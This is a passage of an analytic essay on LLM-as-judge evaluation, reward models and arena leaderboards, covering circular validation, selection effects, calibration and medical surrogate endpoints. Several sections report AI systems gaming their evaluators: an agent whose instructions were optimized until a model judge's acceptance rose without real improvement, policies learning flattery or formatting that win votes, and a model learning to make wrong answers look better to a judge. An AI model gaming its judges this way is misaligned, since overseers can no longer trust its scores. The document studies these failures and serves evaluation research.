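But Umbrela's grades were much less reliable for the reranked systems. Twelve systems scored above 0.95, which suggests they had almost no room for improvement. With human grades, the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Kendall's tau fell from 0.84 to 0.63, so Umbrela and the assessors disagreed about 18% of the pairs, or roughly 320. Among the top 20 systems, tau was only 0.44, which corresponds to disagreement about 28% of the pairs. Researchers most need a reliable ranking of the top systems, since they usually want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

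After reranking with Umbrela's ratings, every system put the documents Umbrela rated highest at the top. When Umbrela overrated a document, the reranked list placed it too high. Umbrela's ratings were also used to score the list, so the error counted in its favor. The scores could still show whether a system had failed to find a document, but not whether the documents were in the wrong order. Dietz and colleagues compare this to treating the top ten results of BM25, a standard keyword-search formula, as the correct answers. BM25 would then get a perfect score on its first ten results, but that would not be evidence that it worked perfectly.

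In this study, optimizing for a judge improved the system, but the judge's score didn't show how much the system had improved or which system was now best. A developer can therefore use a judge to choose answers without accepting its score as proof that the choices were good.

The experiment is an extreme case, because it used the same stored grades for both reranking and evaluation. Even random mistakes in the grades inflated the systems' scores, as in the brain-imaging studies that selected and tested voxels on the same scans. New grades from the same judge would remove some of those random mistakes, but not the judge's consistent ones. The experiment's reranking closely resembles best-of-N sampling. In preference training, the judge influences the policy less directly, so the inflation may be smaller.

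One system in the original competition already included a model evaluator. It scored 0.81 under Umbrela and 0.63 under human grading. Developers can therefore create this problem unintentionally by adopting a technique that resembles the evaluator's. Dietz and colleagues advise against using an evaluation procedure that may be built into the systems under test. They also suggest that, when several models do the grading, the vote of any model related to the system being graded be left out.

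Dietz and colleagues also warn that asking people to approve a model's verdicts differs from asking them to judge for themselves. In experiments they cite, people who saw a model's answer first tended to agree with it even when it was plainly wrong. To keep reviewers alert, they suggest planting false verdicts and rewarding those who catch them.

### A higher score without a better agent

Umbrela's grades improved the search systems because they contained useful information about relevance. But a judge's score can also rise when the system hasn't improved. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of work on agents that review contracts and check documents against company policies. One language model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions, and an automated loop kept or discarded each version based on test scores, often from a model judge.

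In one case, the judge went from accepting 23.1% of the agent's explanations to accepting 80.0%, though the agent had become no better at finding defects in the documents. Someone who saw only the judge's score would have thought the agent had improved greatly.

The evidence in this field report is limited. The test sets contained 9 to 100 cases, and the pass rates came from single runs. But repeating a test usually changed the result by no more than one case, so chance is unlikely to explain so large a rise. The report is good evidence that such a failure can happen in practice, though it can't show how often.

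The same project shows how hard it can be to fix a judge. Wahi tried to bring a judge of code quality closer to a set of reference scores. After tuning, it matched the reference exactly for 80% of the 15 code directories used to tune it, but for only 52% of the full set of 54. Rewriting its instructions four times did not help. Having the judge explain its reasons before giving a score raised exact agreement from 43% to 52%. Even this result is partly circular, because people had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to imitate the human scorers had scored the rest.

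### Judges that correlate well but choose poorly

Before relying on a judge, developers usually check whether its scores correlate with human ratings or another trusted reference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can pass this check and still choose poorly among answers to the same prompt.

In the main test, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores in the dataset, which many developers would consider acceptable. Landesberg then had the judge pick the best answer to each prompt and measured

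$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

where each quality is an average over prompts. The judge recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice among four.

The overall correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts are easy, and all the answers to them are good. If a judge rates those answers high and answers to hard prompts low, its scores will correlate well with the reference, but this doesn't help it choose among answers to one prompt. When Landesberg removed the differences between prompts, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27.

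The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, which made matters worse. Suppose four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score, the developer has to pick at random and gets a quality of 0.74 on average, even though the best answer has a quality of 0.90.

The choice of test answers can hide this weakness. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the comparison, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar answers apart, which best-of-N requires. Training a policy on a judge's scores also depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, so a weak judge would presumably provide poor rewards too, but the study didn't test this.

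Stronger judges recovered more of the possible gain. On a sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4% and Llama 3.3 70B 18.6%. Asking the judge to compare answers directly also helped when there were only two. GPT-5 recovered 21.1% when it scored the answers separately and 61.2% when it compared them. However, with four answers and a fixed computing budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer.

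A judge that chooses poorly for individual prompts may still rank models well, because its random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of prompts. Landesberg therefore accepts overall correlation as a reasonable check for a leaderboard, though a consistent bias towards one model would not cancel out.

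## Leaderboards built on public votes

On a public arena such as Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, developers don't choose the raters, the prompts or the baseline, as they do when they test their own models. Visitors supply the prompts and the votes, and Arena counts only votes cast before a visitor learns which models wrote the answers. The voters also far outnumber a hired team. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of 16,038 votes from 6,120 people on the site, whereas InstructGPT had about 40 labelers.

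An arena therefore removes much of the possible overlap between training and testing. The vote doesn't involve the developer's hired raters, written instructions or reward model, and visitors ask things the developer may never have thought of. On the earlier scale of independence, an arena changes the prompts, raters and instructions, but it doesn't add expertise or time.

Voters still see only the finished answers, and many presumably ask a question because they don't know the answer. If they favor confident, neatly formatted answers as much as hired raters do, their votes contain the same error as the training signal. The prompts also reflect who visits the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the arena, mentions a released set of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

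### Training on the arena

Developers who run their arena models on their own servers receive every prompt visitors send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. Of the prompts that reached Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, so developers can see some of the next month's test prompts in advance.

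To estimate how much training on arena data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the arena. They used GPT-4o to compare the copies' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, and also tested the copies on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

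| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge hardly changed. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to the arena. But MMLU doesn't test how well a model handles open-ended requests, and a model that has practised on such requests may have become better at them. The experiment doesn't show whether this happened or the model only picked up a style the judge likes.

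LMArena, the arena's operator, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard uses a model judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that arena ratings would rise as much. This objection is fair because, although ArenaHard's scores have a 98.6% correlation with the arena's rankings, the reranked search systems showed that such agreement can weaken once developers optimize for the test. However, the disputed reading experiment by Wen and colleagues gives some evidence that people respond in a similar way, since training on arena votes raised human approval much more than correctness.

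Developers try to win these votes. In April 2025, the arena listed an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the arena's operators said that this model was customized to optimize for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 comparisons for public review and added the version that Meta had released for download to the arena.

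### Choosing among private versions

A developer can also raise its rating without training on any arena data, by testing several versions under codenames and publishing only the best. Singh and colleagues asked anonymous models on the arena who had trained them, and identified 27 private Meta models shortly before the release of Llama 4. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the model Meta then made public took second place.

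How much this helps depends on why the versions' ratings differ. Suppose first that all of them are equally good, so that only the luck of the votes separates them. Between evenly matched models, a rating from $n$ votes has a standard error of about

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}} = \frac{400}{\ln 10} \cdot \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest of $N$ such ratings exceeds the true one by $i\,\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ on average, where $i$ is the same intensity of selection as in best-of-N sampling.

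If the versions' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points, the observed ratings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20^2 + 6.3^2}$, or about 21. About 91% of the winner's expected lead over the average version would then persist in fresh votes.

| Versions tested | $i$ | Gain if all are equally good | Gain if they differ | Part that fresh votes would confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
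| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 12 | 11 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 32 | 29 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 47 | 43 |

Luck alone therefore adds little to a score, since a 10-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51.4%. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) similarly estimates a gain of 10 points from 27 versions with 3,464 votes each, the median number at launch. If a single model judge with a fixed prompt replaced the voters, the estimate would be 41 points, because collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the errors that come from the judge and its prompt.

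Singh and colleagues report a much larger gain from a simulation, in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. This requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the versions, ten times the noise in a rating from 3,000 votes. An appendix to the paper reports a gain of 50 points from 20 versions, which requires a standard deviation of about 27. The simulation drew the versions' true ratings at random and kept the highest, so its gain comes from finding a version that voters prefer, not from lucky votes.

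"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports a small test on the arena itself. Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. LMArena replies, correctly, that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise, since their ratings had margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points. But a developer who can publish the higher of two ratings benefits from that noise. The 38-point gap between the 32B versions may include a real difference in popularity, though a single pair can't show how much.

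### The operators' reply and the present rules

LMArena calls the variance in the simulation arbitrary. It estimates that a developer who tests 50 versions gains about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. The calculation above gives a similar figure for equally good versions. LMArena also says that any developer may test private versions, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena is defending its own leaderboard and many of the audit's authors work for Cohere, which competes on it.

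LMArena says that a larger gain has to come from substantial improvements in the model. This is right if "improvement" means that voters like the model more. But one version may be more popular because it is more accurate, and another because it flatters people or formats its answers attractively. Fresh votes will confirm both leads, as happens whenever the selection and the check share the same error. If habits like flattery and attractive formatting accounted for half of the variance in the versions' true ratings and were unrelated to quality, they would account for about 19 of the 38 confirmed points in the table's third row.

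The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allow developers to test several private versions of a model, as capacity permits, and to see the results privately. If a developer releases a model that it tested anonymously, the rating is marked preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. LMArena had originally promised this label only when a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, and had set the threshold at 2,000 fresh votes. The rule now covers more models but no longer specifies how many fresh votes are needed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an earlier version dated April 30, has nearly the same rules.

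Fresh votes will remove the effect of luck if they replace the old ones, but adding 3,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones only halves that effect. A developer that wants its model rated on the leaderboard before public release must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, which should prevent a repeat of the confusion over Llama 4.

Developers can still keep the ratings of discarded versions private, which Singh and colleagues had urged the operators to prohibit. Arena also shares conversations from the private tests with developers to help them improve their models. An earlier policy, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, offered them samples of up to 20% of the votes. This sharing gives developers realistic examples of what people ask, but it also means they could train on part of the test.

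### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

Readers of a leaderboard usually don't know how many versions a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden versions it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. They assume that every version is exactly as good as the rival and work out how often the best of $k$ versions would lead by the observed margin through luck.

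The size of lead needed depends on how alike the versions are. If they tend to fail on the same questions, their scores rise and fall together, and picking the best one raises the score less. With a single version, a lead has to be 1.64 times its standard error to pass a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level. In one of Yang and Chen's examples, with 27 versions, it has to be 2.68 times its standard error if the versions' scores have a correlation of 0.56, and 2.31 times if the correlation is 0.86. A correction that assumes nothing about the correlation requires 2.90 times.

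Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their accuracy on fixed benchmarks. Of 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers, 391 were too small to pass even the test for a single version. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. That lead would pass the test for 27 hidden versions only if their correlation were at least 0.69, or 0.85 after further adjustments, and outsiders cannot measure this correlation.

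These figures don't carry over directly to an arena, where different versions answer different prompts for different voters. The chance errors in their scores are probably closer to independent there, so a lead would need to be nearer the strict threshold. The method also assumes that the developer settled on its set of versions before seeing any results. The guarantee doesn't cover a developer that tests a few versions, studies the conversations and then builds more. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators either ask developers for the number of candidates and a record of how they settled on the set, or confirm the winner on independent data.

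Selection inflates the top score even when developers hide nothing, because the leader in any noisy ranking has probably been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks that doesn't use votes, and estimates that the two leaders' tied score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the 13 records set in 2025 beat the previous record by less than that.

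### Predicting the votes

Training a model and collecting thousands of votes on it is expensive, so developers would like to know in advance which reward model will produce a popular policy. Frick and colleagues tested this with nine reward models. Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team paired the answer it scored highest on each prompt with another of the 16. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each set of pairs. Over six days in September 2024, arena visitors cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained copies and three unaltered Llama models. The most popular copy reached a rating of 1216, compared with 1178 for the original model, while four of the nine rated slightly below the original.

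The best predictor of these ratings was a reward model's accuracy on individual pairs, meaning how often it agreed with the human vote in the sample of 16,038. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their measures and the ratings. The correlation for accuracy was highest, at 0.80, when they judged each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category.

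A reward model's accuracy at ranking 20 existing chatbots barely predicted the votes. This fits Landesberg's finding that good overall correlation can hide poor choices between answers to the same prompt. Frick and colleagues also measured how well the reward models distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones on five benchmarks. These scores predicted the votes, especially in mathematics, but less well than agreement with voters did. Scores on RewardBench, an older test of reward models, correlated negatively with the votes.

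With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, so the evidence for any particular figure is weak. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures on the same nine models, so the best one probably looks better than it is, for the same reason that the best of many private versions does.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the votes were right, because the arena supplied the votes in the accuracy test, 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts, and the final ratings. Suppose that arena voters overrate numbered lists. A reward model that also favors lists will match their votes more often, select answers with lists for training, and produce a policy that wins votes by writing lists. A reward model that gives no extra credit for lists will match fewer votes, and its lower accuracy will correctly predict its policy's lower rating, even if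 that policy's answers are better.

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that correctness and human preference don't necessarily align. When they adjusted the ratings for style, the measures based on votes predicted them slightly less well, while those based on correctness predicted them as well as before. This suggests that some of the agreement between the reward models and the voters was about style.

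Of two reward models from the InternLM2 family, the slightly less accurate one produced the higher-rated policy. The model with 7 billion parameters picked the correct answer from a pair with an average accuracy of 60%, and its policy was rated 1204. The model with 20 billion parameters had an average accuracy of 63%, and its policy was rated 1173. A developer who wanted votes should choose the smaller model, but the ratings don't show that its policy makes fewer mistakes.

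## Evidence from outside the preference signal

Arena votes can show which of two models people like better. To learn which makes fewer mistakes, a developer needs evidence that doesn't come from preferences. Evidence is independent to the extent that it avoids $S$, the error an evaluator shares with the training reward, and this has little to do with who collects it. An outside company that hires similar raters and shows them the same screens will repeat the developer's errors, while a developer that runs its model's programs against a good set of tests will avoid most of them. Readers may still want an outsider to confirm that the developer reported every result.

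A test can avoid some of the errors that raters make while sharing others. Persuasive documentation doesn't affect unit test results, for example, but unit tests can miss a security flaw that raters also miss. Evidence can also lose its independence when developers use it in training. If a set of unit tests becomes a reward, the model can learn to exploit whatever those tests leave out.

### Four sources of outside evidence

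For some questions, a developer can check a model's answer by comparing it with a known solution or, if the answer is a program, by running it. These checks are fast and cheap to repeat, and the tone of the answer doesn't affect the result. Wen and colleagues could see that approval had risen while correctness had not only because they knew the right answers. But most requests have no answer key, and a model may improve on questions that have one without improving on the rest.

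Experts with enough time, sources and software can judge work that has no answer key, such as a legal memo, but hiring them is expensive. Fluent writing can sway experts too, so it helps if they write down what a good answer must contain before they read any answers.

A delayed outcome, such as whether a programmer later has to undo a change, measures usefulness more directly than an opinion of the answer does. But it takes time to observe, and it is noisy because it depends on much besides the model. Suppose that programmers undo 10% of the changes they make with one model and 9% of those they make with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a developer would need about 13,500 changes per model, and might have replaced both models by the time the results arrived. Some delayed outcomes also aren't independent of the preference signal. If training rewards flattery and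 flattered users come back more often, user retention will overrate flattering models too.

Developers who suspect a particular shared error can test for it directly. For example, they can check whether training has made a model overconfident by counting how often it expresses doubt, before and after training, on questions it gets wrong. A small test of a hundred prompts may be enough to detect a large change. But if none of 100 answers shows a fault, the fault's true rate could still be as high as 3%. Targeted tests also find only faults that somebody has thought to look for. OpenAI, for example, had no release test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update.

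### Calibrating a cheap judge

Since one independent test can be worth many repeated win rates, a developer may want to combine a little expensive evidence with cheap scores from a model judge. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a method for this and calls the source of the expensive labels the oracle. In the paper's main test, five versions of a chatbot answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The base version was Llama 3.3 70B. The others were a second run of the same model, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the base model instructed to confuse and mislead users.

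The method has six steps:

1. An inexpensive judge, here GPT-4.1 nano, scores every answer from 0 to 100.
2. The oracle scores a small random sample of the base version's answers, sometimes as few as 5%.
3. The developer uses this sample to fit a curve $f$ that predicts the oracle's score from the judge's. The curve may not fall as the judge's score rises, and its average prediction must match the average label. It can also take account of length, because judges often overrate long answers.
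4. The developer converts all the judge's scores with this curve, averages them, and adds the average error that remains on the labelled answers.
5. To get an interval, the developer repeats the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the data and refits the curve each time.
6. For each new version, the developer buys another 50 to 200 labels and checks whether the curve's errors still average zero. If they don't, the developer fits a new curve for that version or declines to report a score.

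If $s_i$ is the judge's score for answer $i$, $y_j$ is the oracle's label for answer $j$, and there are $n$ answers and $m$ labels, the estimate in step 4 is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(s_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(y_j - f^{-}(s_j)\big)$$

Here $f^{-}$ is a curve fitted without the answer in question, so that the correction doesn't suffer from overfitting.

With labels for 5% of about 5,000 prompts, the method ordered 99% of pairs of versions correctly. This cost $4.05, compared with $55 for having the oracle score everything. At the same price per label, auditing the four new versions would add between $0.44 and $1.76. Averaged over all the sample sizes and labelling rates that Landesberg and Narayan tried, the method ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

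Even without calibration, the judge's scores ordered 91% of pairs correctly. Five versions form only ten pairs, and four of those include the deliberately unhelpful version, which should be easy to rank. Calibration improved the scores themselves much more, reducing the typical error from 0.083 to less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. None of the 95% intervals based on raw scores contained the oracle's average, while about 95% of the calibrated ones did.

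The audit passed three of the new versions and correctly rejected the unhelpful one, whose calibrated score was 0.31 too high. But even without an audit, most developers would notice a model that tries to mislead everyone. A smaller bias is harder to detect. If the curve's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 100 labels has a standard error of 0.02 and will usually miss a bias of 0.03.

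### What the oracle was

The oracle was GPT-5, another OpenAI model, and it received the same instructions as the judge. The main test therefore shows that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's scores. It can't reveal errors that both models make. Landesberg and Narayan expect developers to use human raters or business outcomes instead. They assume the oracle reflects what the people concerned value, and treat the choice of oracle as outside the scope of their work. That choice matters most for circular validation. If a developer used the raters who had labelled the training comparisons, the method would calibrate the judge to those raters' mistakes, and every audit could still pass.

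A smaller experiment used unit tests for Python programs as a more independent oracle. The judge, GPT-4o mini, estimated each program's chance of passing. Calibration reduced the error by 18% with 49 labels and by 60% with 244. These figures cover only two new versions. Both were GPT-4o with different prompts and had nearly the same pass rate as the base version, so calibration was easy.

The audit also rejected GPT-4o mini's scores for its own programs, which were 6.5 percentage points too high after calibration. Landesberg and Narayan suggest self-preference as the cause. However, 87.4% of the base version's programs passed their tests, compared with 80.9% of GPT-4o mini's. That difference is also 6.5 points, so the calibrated judge gave both models about the same pass rate. A judge that can hardly tell working programs from faulty ones would do this whichever model wrote them, and elsewhere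 in the paper, model verdicts on code are barely better than guesses.

### Correcting a win rate with 100 labels

Suppose a judge compares a model with a baseline on 2,000 prompts and prefers the model on 70% of them. The developer picks 100 of these comparisons at random and has specialists choose the better response in each without seeing the judge's verdicts.

| | Specialists prefer the model | Specialists prefer the baseline | Total |
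|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the model | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Judge prefers the baseline | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

When the judge chose the model, the specialists agreed 69% of the time. When it chose the baseline, they chose the model 23% of the time. Applying these rates to all 2,000 comparisons gives

$$0.70 \times \frac{48}{70} + 0.30 \times \frac{7}{30} = 0.48 + 0.07 = 0.55$$

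The uncertainty comes mostly from the small number of labels, and slightly from the limited number of prompts:

$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{0.70(0.69)(0.31) + 0.30(0.23)(0.77)}{100} + \frac{0.70(0.30)(0.69 - 0.23)^2}{2000}} \approx 0.045$$

The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 64%. The developer can reject the judge's figure of 70%, but can't yet rule out that the model is no better than the baseline. If the observed rate held, the developer would need about 325 labels to rule that out.

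The 100 specialist verdicts alone would give an interval from 45% to 65%. Adding the judge's 2,000 verdicts narrows it only about as much as another 20 specialist verdicts would. A judge that agreed with the specialists on more than 71 out of 100 comparisons would help more.

### Reusing a correction

Labels are expensive, so a developer may want to correct later win rates with the same 100. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adapts a formula from medical screening that seems to allow this. Let $q_1$ be the share of the model's true wins that the judge recognizes, $q_0$ the share of its true losses that the judge recognizes, and $\hat p$ the judged win rate. The corrected win rate is

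$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the example, $q_1$ is 48/55 and $q_0$ is 23/45, so the formula again gives 55%. If both rates stay the same, the formula works for a new model with a different true win rate.

Further training against the same judge can change these rates. Suppose the next model also deserves to win 55% of the time but has learned to make its losing answers look better. The judge now mistakes 31 of every 45 true losses for wins, up from 22. The judged win rate rises to 79%, and the formula with the old rates gives a corrected rate of 78%, which is 23 points too high. The judge's new mistakes add only 9 points to the judged win rate, but the formula magnifies them because it divides by 0.38.

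*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar result. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, for which $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ was only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's and 0 for random guessing. A different method that used separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

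Fiedler recommends that evaluators report $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ for each model and weaken their claims when it is low or differs between models. Checking whether it differs requires labels for every model, so evaluators still have to do much of the labeling they were trying to avoid.

Other corrections fail under other changes. When Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on comparisons that the model won 30% of the time and tested on comparisons that it won about 51% of the time, their own method was off by 14 points, while the screening formula stayed within one point. That formula stays accurate when the model's win rate changes, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same.

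### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they replace an outcome that matters to patients with one that is easier to measure, called a surrogate endpoint. Trials of osteoporosis drugs, for example, have had to follow large numbers of people for two to five years to count how many broke a bone. In December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) accepted the change in hip bone density after 24 months as an alternative to counting fractures in trials with postmenopausal women at risk of fracture.

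A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome isn't enough. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, requires that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He turns this into a condition on the rate at which patients reach the outcome over time. For a single outcome $y$, surrogate $s$ and treatment $x$, it amounts to

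$$P(y \mid s, x) = P(y \mid s)$$

Once the surrogate is known, the treatment must provide no further information about the outcome. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome.

When a model is the judge, its verdict is the surrogate and the training method is the treatment. In the worked example, 69% of the first model's judged wins were real, compared with 61% (48 of 79) of the second model's. The same verdict is weaker evidence for the second model, so the verdict fails Prentice's condition. Landesberg and Narayan's audit is less strict because it requires only that the judge's errors average zero. A judge that overrated a model's medical answers and underrated its recipes by the same amount could pass.

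A surrogate typically fails when a treatment also affects the outcome by another route. After a heart attack, frequent extra heartbeats are a sign of danger, so doctors gave patients drugs that suppress them. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* describes a trial in which 1,498 such patients received a placebo or one of two such drugs. The trial stopped early, after an average follow-up of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die.

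Bone density has also failed as a proxy for bone strength. In a four-year trial described in *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention*, sodium fluoride increased spine density by 8.2% relative to a placebo but tripled fractures outside the spine. The trial shows that a drug can make bones denser without making them stronger, though it doesn't refute the FDA's decision, which concerns density at the hip and rests on trials of other drugs.

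Prentice expected this, and defined a surrogate only relative to the treatments being compared. He says blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood-pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a judge may correctly rank models that differ in how much they know but fail on a model trained to satisfy the judge, because that training can raise the score without improving the answers, much as fluoride raised bone density without preventing fractures.

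Prentice's condition is hard to establish in practice, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes it as conceptually important but of limited use. Statisticians later began to compare many trials to see whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome (Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). From this they can calculate the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit. The case for hip density used this approach. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density* uses patient data from more than 50 randomized trials, including those behind every osteoporosis drug approved in the United States.

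Even so, *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) warns that a drug with a new mechanism may need additional evidence. It also notes that the trials link average changes in density to average reductions in fractures, but don't show that one patient's density predicts whether that patient will break a bone.

A developer could build a similar record by comparing past models on both judged win rate and specialist assessment. If larger gains in win rate had regularly come with larger gains in specialist assessment, a new win rate from the same kind of training would be stronger evidence of improvement. The record might not apply to a new training method, just as a record from past drug trials might not apply to a drug with a new mechanism. Few developers have anything close to 50 past comparisons.

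### When there is no correct answer to check

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes construct validity as whether a measurement accurately reflects what it is meant to measure. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to validate psychological tests of qualities, such as anxiety, that can't be measured directly. Researchers predict how the quality should relate to other things they can observe, then test those predictions. If a win rate measures the usefulness of writing advice, for instance, teachers who don't know which model gave the advice should prefer the essays revised with the winning model's help.

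In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added a test that helps detect shared error. They measured several qualities, each by several methods. Different methods' measurements of the same quality should correlate with each other, and more strongly than one method's measurements of different qualities. Suppose that raters score answers for accuracy and warmth, while fact-checkers measure accuracy separately. If the raters' accuracy scores correlate at 0.7 with their own warmth scores but only 0.3 with the fact-checkers' results, both of the raters' scores probably reflect their general impression of the answer.

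Agreement between two benchmarks can mislead, because something else may raise scores on both even if they don't measure the same ability. Kearns applied a standard statistical model of human abilities to language-model benchmarks and found one dominant factor, which seemed to reflect the size of the language models.

Inconsistencies in a language model's advice show that some of it is wrong, even when the correct answer is unknown. Alexander and Kling found such inconsistencies when they gave a water-quality survey to six models, which advised a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at various tax levels and cast 16,200 votes in all. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 cases, even when the policy would cost a household with an income of $75,000 about $3,000 a year. But when asked for the most that a household with a higher income should pay, it gave typical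 answers between $575 and $1,650. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o put a lower value on improving a whole region than on improving a single local watershed inside it.

At an income of $75,000, the two models that passed every test, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave valuations that averaged about four and six times those of the original survey's respondents. The respondents may have been wrong too, so the gap doesn't show which figure is right. Alexander and Kling add that a model could pass the tests by following a simple rule, such as a fixed share of income reduced for distance.

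A sound judge of preference comparisons shouldn't change its verdict when the answers swap places, or prefer an answer because a false statement has been added to it. A judge that fails either test is unreliable, but passing is weaker evidence of reliability. For example, a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself or change its verdict when the answers were swapped.

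### Who validates the outside standard

Each of these standards needs its own validation, which requires a further standard. The sociologist Harry Collins described a version of this problem in *Changing Order* (1985) and called it the experimenter's regress.

Collins's main case was the search for gravitational waves. From 1969, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large aluminium bars, but other groups found nothing with their own detectors. Physicists couldn't tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether it should be finding waves, and they couldn't know that without a working detector. Collins argued that experimental results alone couldn't break this circle, and that physicists reached agreement partly through persuasion and judgements of one another's competence.

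A dispute over a win rate can take the same form. If specialists reject a model that raters like, one side can say that the raters missed errors, and the other that the specialists don't understand what users need. Calibration may not settle the dispute. Physicists tested their detectors with artificial pulses of energy, but Collins pointed out that they were assuming gravitational waves would affect the detectors in the same way. A developer that tests its specialists by planting false claims in answers likewise assumes that the planted errors resemble the model's own.

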